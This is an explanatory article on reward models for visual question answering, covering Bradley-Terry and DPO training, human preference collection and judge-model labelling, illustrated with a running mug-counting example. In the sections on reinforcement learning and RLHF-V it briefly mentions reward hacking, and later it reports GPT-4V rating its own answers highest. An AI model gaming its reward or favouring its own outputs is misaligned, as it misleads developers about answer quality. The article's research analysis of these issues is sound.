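# Reward models for visual question answering: learning from human and judge-model preferences

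## What a reward model for image questions does

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a text question about an image. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) proposed an open-ended form of the task, in which a person may ask anything about a picture, from the number of bikes in it to whether a pizza is vegetarian, and the system has to produce its own answer. A reward model for VQA is a second model that takes the image, the question and a candidate answer and returns a score or a verdict. Developers use this output in place of the opinion of a person, who would have to look at the picture and read the answer. It helps them choose among several answers to the same question and train the model that writes the answers.

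Today's answers come from vision-language models (VLMs), language models that also take images as input, which some papers call multimodal large language models. A language model works on a sequence of tokens, short pieces of text represented as lists of numbers, so an image has to be converted to the same form. Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a common design. A vision encoder converts the image into a grid of feature vectors, a small network compresses each 2×2 block of vectors into one visual token, and the language model processes the visual tokens and the words of the question as one sequence.

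In Google's Gemma 3 models, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), an image of 896×896 pixels becomes 4,096 patches, which are averaged into 256 visual tokens, one for every square of 56×56 pixels. Newer models let the developer choose how many tokens to use, and the choice affects accuracy. In Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the 31-billion-parameter model scores 92.0 on InfographicVQA, a test of questions about infographics, with up to 1,120 tokens per image, and 82.8 with up to 280. With the same reduction, the 12-billion-parameter model, which has no separate vision encoder, drops from 88.4 to 58.7. Reward models for VQA are usually built from VLMs too, so they receive the image as the same kind of tokens as the answering model (the VLM whose answers they score) and can miss the same small details.

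### Why matching strings is not enough

Agrawal and colleagues graded answers without any second model. They collected ten human answers to each question and compared strings:

$$\text{accuracy} = \min\left(\frac{\text{number of people who gave that answer}}{3},\ 1\right)$$

Before comparing answers, they lowercased the text, turned number words into digits, and removed punctuation and articles. This suited the data because 89.32% of the human answers were a single word. They avoided softer similarity measures because those often group words that a grader needs to distinguish, such as "left" and "right".

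Suppose a photo shows three mugs on a table and the question is "How many mugs are on the table?" Answer A is "Three". Answer B is "There are four ceramic mugs on the wooden table: three white ones in a row and a blue one behind them." If at least three of the ten people wrote "3" or "three", string matching correctly gives A full marks and B nothing. But it also gives nothing to "There are three mugs on the table". A looser rule, substring matching, accepts any answer that contains the reference answer, the known correct answer used for comparison. This rule accepts the full sentence, but it also accepts B, because B contains the word "three". *MemLens* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory in VLMs, reports both problems with current models. They often wrap a correct answer in several sentences of reasoning, and substring matching gives credit for reasoning that only mentions the reference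 answer.

In *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal (2023) measured how often string matching misjudges answers. Five crowdworkers judged each of about 22,100 model answers. For 16.33% of the questions, at least four of the five called the answer correct while string matching scored it below 0.5. For 1.72%, string matching gave a high score to an answer that people rejected. The researchers reviewed 400 of the wrongly failed answers by hand and found that the most common causes were questions with several valid answers (34.25%), answers with more or less detail than the references (27.75%) and synonyms (21%). Many of those answers were only a few words long, so the problem is probably worse with the paragraphs that VLMs write now.

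To fix this, they showed a language model the question, the reference answers and the candidate answer, and asked it to rate the candidate from 1 to 3. With GPT-3.5 as the rater, the rank correlation with human judgments rose from 0.60 to 0.69. GPT-3.5 also made mistakes, such as accepting "sink" as an answer to "What is this kind of sink called?" Variants of this method are now common. The grading prompt in *VISTAQA* (2026) allows paraphrases but requires counts to match exactly, so answer B should fail. *Beyond Entity Recognition* (2026) tries an exact match first and sends only the answers that don't match to three models, which decide by majority vote.

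All of these methods need a reference answer. A benchmark question about the number of mugs in an image comes with one, but nobody has written one for a photo that a user just uploaded. A request to explain a chart also has many good answers that share few words. The reward models covered here have to score such answers from the image and the question, without a reference.

### Correct answers and preferred answers

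When there is no reference answer, developers ask which of two answers is better, but "better" can mean several things. In the mug example, answer A is correct because it is true of the image and answers the question, regardless of who prefers it.

Human preference here means which answer a person picks. Someone who counts the mugs will most likely pick A, but someone in a hurry may pick B because it mentions the material and colours and so seems carefully observed. A judge model, a VLM that scores or compares answers, has preferences in the same limited sense: given the photo and both answers, it outputs A or B. It may output B because it miscounts the mugs or because its training favours detail. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, noted that users and automated judges might both favour longer answers, although longer answers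 from VLMs tend to contain more hallucinations (statements the image does not support).

Human ratings are also noisy when people are asked directly whether an answer is correct. Mañas and colleagues had crowdworkers rate answers as correct or incorrect, and the raters' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. The researchers also checked by hand 400 answers on which the crowd and string matching disagreed, and found that the crowd was wrong on 8.25% of them. Because the sample included only disagreements, that figure is a poor estimate of the crowd's overall error rate.

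### From pairs to scores

A reward model is trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of an image, a question and two answers, with a label marking the better answer. The label may come from a person or a judge model, and the mathematics is the same for both. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) define the reward model as a function $r(v, q, a)$ that maps an image $v$, a question $q$ and an answer $a$ to one number. (Other reward models produce a verdict in text and are trained differently.) We write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the scores of the two mug answers.

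The labels contain no scores, only choices, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 and whose classic use is to estimate the strength of players from the results of their matches. Give each answer a positive strength $e^{r}$, and let its chance of winning be its share of the total strength:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

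Dividing the top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$ leaves an expression in the difference between the scores alone:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then looks for the scores that make the observed labels as probable as possible. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows that this is the same as minimising the average of the following quantity over all the pairs, where "chosen" is the answer that the label favours:

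$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss. In player rankings, many matches help estimate each player's strength, whereas most answers appear in only one or a few comparisons. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) mentions an early step towards solving this problem, a 1973 version by Springall that computes a player's ability as a weighted sum of features. A reward model replaces the weighted sum with a neural network, so it can score answers that nobody has compared.

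Suppose the reward model gives "Three" a score of 1.2 and the four-mug answer 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability that A is preferred is $\sigma(0.8) \approx 0.69$. If the label is A, the loss is $-\log 0.69 \approx 0.37$. With the two scores swapped, the probability falls to 0.31 and the loss rises to 1.17. The table shows a few other cases.

| Score of A | Score of B | Probability that A is preferred | Loss if the label says A | Loss if the label says B |
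|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 1.17 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.31 | 1.17 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 3.0 | −1.0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 4.02 |
| 6.2 | 5.4 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 1.17 |

The loss is larger when the model scores the two choices in the wrong order, and much larger when it does so confidently. The correction grows too, because the slope of the loss has size $1 - P$, where $P$ is the probability that the model gave to the labelled choice. If A is the labelled choice, training pushes its score up relative to the other with a strength of 0.31 in the first row and 0.69 in the second.

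If a hurried labeller chose B, a reward model that scored the true count higher has a loss of 1.17 (last column of the table), and training moves it towards the wrong count, because the formula has no term for correctness. When labellers disagree, the score gap that minimises the average loss depends on how their votes split. If seven in ten prefer A, that gap is $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$, and it would be the same if the seven had voted for the wrong number of mugs.

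In the last row, adding 5 to both scores changes neither the probability nor the loss, because both depend only on the difference between the scores. Every training pair holds two answers to one question about one image, so a reward model could add a different constant for every question and fit its training data equally well. If "Three" scores 1.2 and an answer about a bus in another photo scores 0.9, the scores therefore give no reason to think that the mug answer is better. The 1.2 is also not a probability that the answer is right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that getting a probability from any Bradley-Terry reward model requires a separate calibration step.

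### From scores to better answers

Developers first collect preference pairs, then train the reward model on most of them and test it on the rest. The standard measure, which Li and colleagues also use, is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the answer labelled as better. Developers can then use a reward model that passes in one of three ways.

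Best-of-N samples N answers to a question from the answering model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This leaves the answering model unchanged. *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of re-ranking as a more recent role for reward models than their use in training.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the answering model on preference pairs without running a reward model during training. A reward model can label these pairs beforehand by scoring sampled answers.

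Reinforcement learning from preferences has the answering model write answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the answering model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty for drifting from the starting model limits how far this can go, partly as a guard against reward hacking, where the reward rises and the answers get no better. Sun and colleagues, who were the first to train a VLM in this way, wrote the goal in a form equivalent to

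$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(v, q, a)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the answering model, $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is a frozen copy from before the training, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the probabilities of the two have moved apart. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to where it began.

DPO comes out of this same goal. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the goal has an exact solution: the best model multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turning that around gives the reward in terms of the model:

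$$r(v, q, a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid v, q)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(a \mid v, q)} + \beta \log Z(v, q)$$

The rescaling term $Z$ is hard to compute, because it sums over every possible answer. But it depends only on the image and the question, so it is the same for both answers in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference. It cancels. What remains is a loss that contains the answering model's own probabilities and nothing else that needs training:

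$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(a_{\text{chosen}})}{\pi_{\text{start}}(a_{\text{chosen}})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_{\text{rejected}})}{\pi_{\text{start}}(a_{\text{rejected}})}\right)$$

For the mug pair with a label for A, this raises the probability of "Three" relative to the four-mug answer, each measured against the starting model. DPO is much simpler to run than reinforcement learning, but it is less clear whether it works as well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, reported results on text tasks similar to or better than those of reinforcement learning. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) holds that carefully tuned reinforcement learning with an explicit reward model can outperform DPO.

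## Collecting preferences from people

A reward model and DPO both reproduce the preferences in the labels, so the instructions given to labellers matter as much as the number of labels. Researchers have asked people to look for hallucinations, rewrite the faulty words, grade several answers on fixed scales, or vote for the answer they like. The mug photo and its two answers could get a different label under each instruction.

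### Asking about hallucinations first

Sun and colleagues paid about $3,000 for 10,000 preference pairs for LLaVA-RLHF, the VLM they trained with reinforcement learning. They took conversations about images that they had held out from the model's earlier training and sampled new versions of the last reply from the model. They set the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, to 0.7 so that the replies would differ. Because both replies in a pair came from the same model, labellers had little chance to favour one model's style over another's.

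Crowdworkers saw the image, the conversation so far and the two answers. Their instructions were to pick the more honest answer if one had fewer hallucinations than the other, and to consider helpfulness only if neither had any. On the form, they first chose which answer had fewer hallucinations about the image. If they called it a tie, they then chose which was "more helpful or less incorrect".

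A worker who counts the mugs and follows this form has to choose "Three", even if the four-mug answer is better written. The label therefore tracks correctness more closely than an answer to "Which is better?" would. The judgment is still relative, so if one answer gives four mugs and the other gives five and a teapot that isn't there, the worker chooses the four-mug answer even though it is also wrong. An answer can also avoid hallucinations by making few claims. Sun and colleagues noticed this problem in MMHal-Bench, their hallucination test, where short or evasive answers can score well.

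Each training example records which answer the worker preferred but not why, so pairs judged on hallucinations and pairs judged on helpfulness reach the reward model in the same form. Sun and colleagues trained one reward model on both kinds of pair and left a separate honesty model for future work.

### Correcting the wrong words

Yu, Yao and colleagues, in *RLHF-V*, objected to ranking long answers as a whole. In their main example, two answers describe a photo of a clock tower. One gives the time as 11:50 and the colours of the flags as orange and pink. The other gives the time as about 11:20, puts the flags in the wrong corner and adds several people. Annotators often can't agree on a ranking when each answer has its own flaws. Even when they agree, the label doesn't give the correct time, 15:26.

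They describe the difference between a preferred and a rejected answer as a sum of three parts:

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

$Y_p$ is the behaviour that people prefer, such as getting the time right. $Y_s$ is a shallow pattern that happens to correlate with the label in the data, such as more frequent use of certain words. A model that learns this pattern is vulnerable to reward hacking. $Y_n$ is random variation in wording, which doesn't bias the model but increases the amount of data it needs.

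To isolate $Y_p$, Yu and colleagues had annotators rewrite only the hallucinated segments of a single flawed answer. The corrected text becomes the chosen answer and the original becomes the rejected one. In the four-mug answer, an annotator would change "four" to "three" and delete the blue mug. The mentions of ceramic and the wooden table stay nearly the same, as does the length, so they can't explain the label. This reasoning seems right for most differences of style, although an annotator's own phrasing could still leave a pattern in the corrected segments.

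The dataset has about 1,400 answers from Muffin, the VLM it was meant to improve. The annotated answers average 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Of the corrections, 41.2% concern objects, 20.3% positions and 16.5% numbers, with attributes, actions and other errors making up the rest.

Yu and colleagues also changed DPO so that the corrected words count for more. In place of the usual log-probability of an answer, they use a weighted average over its tokens:

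$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{y_i \in y_u} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{y_i \in y_c} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right]$$

Here $x$ is the image and the prompt, $y_u$ are the unchanged tokens, $y_c$ are the corrected ones, and $N = |y_u| + \gamma |y_c|$ keeps long answers from gaining an advantage. With $\gamma = 5$, a corrected token counts five times as much as an unchanged one.

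People marked the hallucinations in each model's answers to 146 test prompts. The share of answers with at least one hallucination fell from 74.7% for Muffin to 55.5% for the trained model. Only half of that improvement came from the corrections, because fine-tuning Muffin on VQAv2, a large set of image questions with short human answers, had already reduced the rate to 65.1%. Giving corrected tokens extra weight helped little, since ordinary DPO on the same data reached 57.5%.

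In a separate comparison, about 200 corrections reduced hallucinations as much as 2,200 of the ranked pairs from LLaVA-RLHF. The type of label may not be the only reason. The corrected answers were Muffin's own, whereas the ranked ones came from another model, and training on a model's own mistakes may be more effective.

Correction ties the label to correctness more closely than the other designs here, because the annotator has to find the error and write what is true. However, it depends on the annotator noticing every error. It also gives no information about helpfulness, because an accurate but useless answer needs no correction and so produces no pair.

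### Grading and ranking several answers

For *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) put much more labour into each question. They took over 10 million dialogues from existing datasets, grouped the images by similarity and sampled from every group, which left 29,997 questions. About 23,800 of these test image understanding, and the others cover video and safety. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two open models with 72 billion parameters answered the image questions. Because the answers come from different models, they differ in style as well as accuracy, unlike the pairs in LLaVA-RLHF.

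More than 50 annotators worked on the answers for two months. Eight researchers in the field supported them, checked samples and sent poor work back. For each answer, an annotator gave a grade on three five-level scales:

- **Faithfulness:** whether the objects, their attributes and the relations between them match the image.
- **Helpfulness:** whether the answer follows the user's instructions and adds to their understanding.
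- **Ethics:** whether the answer is safe, fair and respectful of privacy.

The annotator wrote a short reason for the grades, ranked all the answers and explained the ranking. A ranking of four answers gives up to six pairs, so 30,000 questions yielded more than 120,000 pairs.

The paper's main text gives an average of over 8 minutes for each question in the long-answer group, while an appendix gives 6. At those rates, the group's 9,575 questions took roughly 950 to 1,300 hours. Each ranking yields six pairs, so 8 minutes per question works out to 80 seconds per pair, although six pairs from one ranking hold less information than six separate comparisons.

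Annotators also broke ties by writing new answers. When all the answers were equally poor, they wrote a correct one to serve as the chosen answer. When the answers were equally good, they made a bad one by picking a wrong option or inserting errors into the text. The preference labels in these pairs are therefore based on correctness by design.

Accuracy and ranking are less closely connected in the ordinary pairs. The guidelines have annotators consider all the criteria in the final ranking but set no order of priority, so a helpful answer with a small error can rank above an accurate but curt one. The faithfulness scale also rewards detail. Its top grade is for answers that are exceptionally precise and "include useful additional details", so "Three" could get the second-highest grade at best. A developer could still train on the faithfulness grades alone, because the dataset records the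 three kinds of grades separately. Zhang and colleagues note that current training methods make little use of these grades.

### Votes on public comparison sites

On a public comparison site, a user uploads an image, asks a question and gets answers from two unnamed models. After the user votes, the site reveals which models they were. *WildVision* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) collected 8,076 votes this way in 102 days and let users add a reason for their vote. Users chose the left answer 2,932 times and the right one 2,839 times. They picked no winner in more than a quarter of the votes, calling 979 comparisons a tie and marking both answers as bad in 1,326.

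The larger source is Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now Arena, which began with text and added images in June 2024. LMSYS's *The Multimodal Arena is Here!* (2024) reported 17,429 votes from the first two weeks. LMArena's *Vision Arena* (2025) listed 532,681 votes on 79 models on 6 October 2025, and Arena (2026) listed 694,202 votes on 102 models by 13 March 2026. Votes have come in at a steady rate of roughly 1,000 a day since images were added. These votes are a small part of the more than 82 million that Arena (2026) reported for all types of task in June 2026.

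*VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) made part of this data public, releasing 30,000 comparisons with votes from about 14,000 users. The users were not paid to vote, but they got free access to the models, sponsored by companies that run models. To protect privacy, the researchers filtered out content with human faces, so the dataset holds few preferences about pictures of people.

The labels record what users liked, by their own standards. Many users ask about homework problems, who painted a picture, or where a photo was taken. These users often don't know the answer and can't check it, so their votes may depend on how convincing the answer sounds.

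Chou and colleagues measured how far style goes with the votes. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the competing VLMs and added terms for differences in style:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(\beta_i - \beta_j + \gamma \cdot z)$$

Here $\beta_i$ and $\beta_j$ are the strengths of the two models, $z$ contains the normalised differences between their answers in length, formatting and number of entities mentioned, and $\gamma$ contains the weight of each difference. Length has the largest weight overall, at 0.27. Its weight is 0.46 for requests to describe an image and 0.19 for homework. Between two equally strong models, one unit of extra length raises the longer answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 61% for descriptions and 55% for homework. For questions about which object, place or person an image shows, the number of entities mentioned has a larger weight (0.25) than length (0.17).

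These weights show where votes are weakest as evidence of accuracy, though they don't prove that users were wrong, because a longer description may be a better one. The weights for length are highest for descriptions, humour and creative writing, which are more common in the voted comparisons than in ordinary chats on the same site. Homework and diagrams, where an answer is more often plainly right or wrong, are less common.

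Arena now trains a reward model on millions of these votes and uses it to rank new models before enough people have voted. The system, called AutoEval, covers images as well as text. It takes a real prompt and an existing answer, has the new model answer the same prompt, scores both answers and turns the difference into a probability that counts as a vote. When Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and tested it on models released later, the rank correlation with the scores from live votes was above 0.98. This is strong evidence that the reward model can stand in for the site's users when ranking models, but it is not evidence that either the reward model or the users favour correct answers.

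Arena also describes problems with using votes as training data. Users' expectations change over time, so old votes become less representative. Different users value different qualities. A tie can mean that both answers were good or that both were bad, and training only on wins and losses discards that information.

The designs differ most when neither answer is right, for example when one gives four mugs and the other gives five.

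| Collection | Who labels | What decides the label | When both answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Crowdworkers | Fewer hallucinations, then helpfulness | The less wrong answer becomes the chosen one |
| Yu and colleagues | Annotators | The corrected text beats the original | The annotator writes a correct version |
| Zhang and colleagues | Over 50 annotators with 8 experts | Overall rank on three criteria | If they are equally poor, the annotator writes a correct answer |
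| Lu and colleagues | Users of a public site | The user's own preference | The user can mark both as bad |

### How often people agree

Lu and colleagues compared users' votes with the labels of two experts on 100 samples and found 72.5% agreement on average. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.59 out of 1. Chou and colleagues had three experts, all PhD students, label 100 comparisons from their site. Excluding ties, users agreed with experts on 72% of comparisons, and experts agreed with each other on 77%. With ties included, the figures were 56% and 59%. In a sample this small, the differences between user-expert and expert-expert agreement could easily be due to chance.

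The 77% also limits how well any reward model can do. If a share $p$ of experts would choose answer A, two experts who judge independently agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Setting this to 0.77 gives $p \approx 0.87$. If experts disagreed equally often on every pair, a reward model that always predicted the majority's choice would match a single expert's label 87% of the time. If instead experts were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, it would match 77% of the time. Other mixtures give rates in between. An accuracy of 80% on such labels may therefore be close to the best possible.

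Averaging removes much of this noise. Chou and colleagues ranked the VLMs once from 516 expert labels and once from the site's votes, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.88. But averaging doesn't remove a preference that most voters share, such as one for longer answers.

### Label errors in two judge benchmarks

Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, found many wrong human labels in two widely used tests of judge models, MLLM-as-a-Judge (7,756 comparison pairs) and VL-RewardBench (1,247 pairs). They reviewed the data by hand and corrected the errors they found before running their experiments, but they don't report how many labels they changed.

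Their four printed examples all come from VL-RewardBench and can be judged by looking carefully at the picture or the answers. One question asks how many tracks are visible in the snow. The image clearly shows several, but the answer labelled by humans as better is that there is "only a single trace". Another asks which way to push a toy car to bring it closer to an American flag. Both answers are "left", and the one labelled as better is the longer one, which places the flag to the right of the car but still recommends pushing the car left.

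Corrections can also contain errors. In an example about counting flags, the printed label favours an answer of 27, which is far too low. The caption explains why the other answer is better and states that the human chose it, which contradicts the label.

A wrong label in a benchmark penalises a judge model for being right. About a dozen wrong labels in VL-RewardBench would lower a perfect judge's score by one percentage point. VL-RewardBench may also have a higher share of wrong labels than an ordinary collection, because it kept only pairs that several smaller models got wrong, and a model that judges a mislabelled pair correctly is counted as wrong.

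Labels that favour detail are a subtler problem than outright errors. GPT-4o judged the human-preferred answer to be the more informative one in about 68% of the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs. A judge with informativeness bias, the tendency to favour more informative answers even when they are wrong about the image, would therefore often match the human label.

### Are human labels worth the cost?

Zhang and colleagues justify their two months of annotation by arguing that models lack the fine perception the work needs. Their examples make a good case on one point, that a person can reject every answer and write a correct one, whereas a judge model that has to rank the answers will usually put one of them first. One geometry question asks for the length of a side but doesn't give enough information to calculate it. Two models answered anyway, and GPT-4o, ranking the answers by the same criteria as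 the annotators, put one of the wrong answers first. The human annotator noticed that the question had no solution. Another question asks about something that doesn't appear in the image, and several models answer as if it did.

Zhang and colleagues' measurements are less convincing. On 170 pairs from their own dataset, GPT-4o agreed with the human label 74% of the time. The labels come from the same project, so any annotator mistake counts against GPT-4o. They don't report how often their annotators agreed with each other. If the rate was close to the 77% that Chou and colleagues found among PhD students, GPT-4o agreed with the labels nearly as often as another person would. The two datasets differ, so this comparison is rough, and GPT-4o dates from 2024.

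The results by question type don't fit the argument either. Zhang and colleagues say long answers are especially hard to judge because small errors in them are easy to miss, yet GPT-4o matched 95% of the labels on long answers and only 56% on short ones. Each group has just ten questions, so these figures could change a lot with more data.

Human labels have a clearer advantage when the goal is to predict what people like. Arena's reward model for text predicts users' votes 8–10% more accurately than judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. That result covers only text preferences, so it doesn't show that people are better than judge models at checking an answer against an image.

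Money for improving correctness is probably best spent on having people write down what is true, as in the corrections of Yu and colleagues and the tie-breaking answers in MM-RLHF. Paying for more quick votes mostly gives a more precise estimate of what voters like. Zhang and colleagues propose using a reward model trained on their data to label some examples alongside human annotators, which would make a larger dataset affordable.

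## Collecting preferences from judge models and from edited answers

The human labels for LLaVA-RLHF cost about 30 cents a pair, and those for MM-RLHF took two months. Researchers who need more pairs can label them without asking people to compare answers. They can have a stronger model score the answers, have an open model check each answer claim by claim, or edit a good answer to make it worse, so that they already know which of the two versions is better.

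### Scores from a stronger model

GPT-4V, a VLM that OpenAI released in 2023, produced the labels in the VLFeedback dataset. Li, Xie and colleagues built the first version in *Silkie* (2023), using 80,258 questions and instructions about images from nine existing datasets. The images include documents, medical scans and ordinary photos. In *VLFeedback* (2024), Li, Xie and colleagues added 2,127 prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers, which brought the dataset to about 82,400 instructions, 67,000 images and 399,400 preference pairs.

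For each instruction, they picked at least four models at random from a pool of 12 that included GPT-4V, and had each write an answer. GPT-4V then received the image, the instruction and four answers in a single request. It gave each answer three ratings from 1 to 5, with reasons. One rating covers ethics (safety, privacy, fairness and harm). The guide for the other two is roughly as follows.

| Rating | Helpfulness | Visual faithfulness |
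|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not relevant or helpful | Significantly inaccurate |
| 2 | Some relevant information but little help | Some inaccuracies or minor deviations |
| 3 | Moderately helpful, perhaps with minor issues | Moderately faithful, perhaps with subtle inaccuracies |
| 4 | Addresses the request effectively | Faithful to the image |
| 5 | Adds valuable insights | Highly faithful |

The researchers averaged each answer's three ratings. For any two answers to the same instruction, they labelled the one with the higher average as better and discarded ties. Six pairs per instruction would have given about 494,000 pairs, but the dataset has about a fifth fewer, probably mostly because of ties.

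Averaging the scores lets helpfulness make up for errors. Suppose GPT-4V gives "Three" a 5 for faithfulness and a 3 for helpfulness, and gives the four-mug answer a 3 and a 5. If both get a 5 for ethics, both average 4.33 and the pair is discarded. If GPT-4V instead gives the four-mug answer a 4 for faithfulness, that wrong answer becomes the chosen one. The form that Sun and colleagues gave their crowdworkers prevents this by putting the question about hallucinations first.

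To check the labels, Li and colleagues had people compare the overall quality of the answers in 200 random pairs, using the same guide as GPT-4V. GPT-4V agreed with people 76% of the time on average, and people agreed with each other equally often. On 200 pairs from the safety prompts, the figures were 71% and 69%. GPT-4V therefore seems to apply the guide about as consistently as another person would, but the comparison didn't test how often either was right about the image. For the first version of the dataset, the reported agreement between GPT-4V and people was 83.1%, based on only 100 pairs. Samples this small have a margin of error of six to eight percentage points, so the drop to 76% may be chance.

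Two of the printed disagreements show what kinds of error end up in the labels. One question asks whether there is an analog clock with a white frame on the wall. All the human annotators said there is, but GPT-4V failed to detect it. It gave full marks to the answer that said there was no such clock, and gave the correct answer a 1 for faithfulness. The other question asks for the main objects in a picture of a barn. All the annotators preferred the short answer, "a cow and a calf, both standing in a barn", but GPT-4V rated a long, rambling answer about two cows and their ear tags higher. Its output noted that the long answer wrongly called the picture black and white, yet it still gave that answer a 4 for helpfulness and a 3 for faithfulness. It gave the short answer a 1 for both.

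GPT-4V also gave its own answers the highest average rating, 4.70, compared with 3.95 for the next model. It was probably the strongest model in the pool, so some of that lead is deserved, but Li and colleagues acknowledge a possible bias towards its own style and towards detailed answers. To test whether such biases could explain why the ratings were useful for training, they trained Qwen-VL-Chat, an open VLM, with DPO on pairs in which the longest answer was always preferred, and separately on pairs in which GPT-4V's answer was always preferred. Its perception score on MME, a general benchmark for VLMs, fell from 1,439 to 1,334 with the first set and 1,210 with the second. With the actual ratings, it rose to 1,540. The ratings therefore contain useful information beyond length and authorship, even if both affect them.

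### Checking one claim at a time

Open models of that period were much worse at rating whole answers. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, made the task easier by splitting it up. A language model extracts the factual claims from an answer, leaving out opinions, and rewrites each one as a yes-or-no question. An open VLM then looks at the image and answers each question separately. If it gives "no" a higher probability than "yes", the claim counts as rejected. The score of the answer is minus the number of rejected claims:

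$$S = -\,\left|\{c : p_{\text{no}}(c) > p_{\text{yes}}(c)\}\right|$$

For the four-mug answer, a labelling model that sees the photo correctly would produce something like this.

| Question made from the claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Are there four mugs on the table? | No |
| Are the mugs ceramic? | Yes |
| Is the table wooden? | Yes |
| Are there three white mugs in a row? | Yes |
| Is there a blue mug behind the white ones? | No |

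The longer answer scores −2 and gets no credit for mentioning the ceramic and the wooden table. "Three" makes one claim, that there are three mugs on the table, and scores 0, so it becomes the chosen answer.

Yu and colleagues also tried scoring by the share of rejected claims. By that rule, adding five true remarks about the kitchen to the four-mug answer would improve its score, because the share would fall from 40% to 20%. People agreed with 96.7% of the pairs made by counting and 83.3% of those made by share. However, counting favors answers that make few claims, because they have few chances to be wrong. "There are some mugs on the table" would also score 0. The researchers therefore dropped pairs with very short chosen answers, which might well include the mug pair, until the average difference in length was less than one word.

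When the same labelling model rated whole answers instead, people agreed with only 66.7% of its pairs. That large gap strongly supports splitting, but Yu and colleagues counted a pair as correct if people found the chosen answer at least as good as the other. Ties therefore count in the model's favour, and 96.7% isn't comparable with GPT-4V's 76%. The VLFeedback pairs reached 92.3% on Yu and colleagues' measure. The sample may also have been as small as 30, since 96.7%, 83.3% and 66.7% match 29, 25 and 20 out of 30.

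As in LLaVA-RLHF, both answers in a pair come from the same model, and an experiment suggests that this matters a great deal. Yu and colleagues replaced the chosen answers with more accurate, human-corrected ones. The model trained on the new pairs mentioned absent objects in 25.7% of its image descriptions, compared with 10.1% for the model trained on the original pairs. Yu and colleagues suspect that the human text introduced shallow patterns, a problem that RLHF-V's corrections were meant to avoid.

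The labelling model doesn't have to be stronger than the answering model. OmniLMM, an open VLM with 12 billion parameters, checked the claims in its own answers, and training on the resulting pairs reduced the share of its answers in which people found a hallucination from 52.7% to 35.6%. This is possible because checking a single claim is easier than writing a full answer without errors. Self-checking can't help when the model makes the same mistake in both roles, such as counting four mugs in a picture of three.

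### Judges that learn from their own labels

A model can also improve as a judge without labels from people or from a stronger model. (LLaVA-Critic, by contrast, learned to judge from a stronger model.) Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, started with Llama-3.2-11B, an open VLM from Meta, and 100,000 prompts with images. They made pairs in two ways, depending on the type of answer:

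- For captions and other long answers, the model wrote two answers and then inserted errors into one of them, such as a wrong number or attribute, while keeping its style and length.
- For short answers, numbers and multiple choice, the model answered many times. The most common answer became the chosen one if at least five samples agreed on it, and a random different answer became the rejected one.

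The model then judged each pair and wrote its reasons, once with the chosen answer first and once with it second. Lin and colleagues kept the judgments only if both matched the label, which removed cases where the model chose an answer because it came first. They trained the model on the remaining reasons and verdicts, then repeated the process with the improved judge.

After four rounds, average accuracy over the three categories of VL-RewardBench had risen from 38.3% to 53.8%, despite a drop from 52.1% to 48.8% in the third round. Chance is 50%, so most of the gain came from getting up to chance level on a benchmark that selected pairs that small models get wrong. On Multimodal RewardBench, which also tests judges against human and ground-truth labels, accuracy rose only from 49.9% to 53.9%. Accuracy on safety barely changed (31.7% to 32.9%), which makes sense because neither way of making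 pairs produces unsafe answers.

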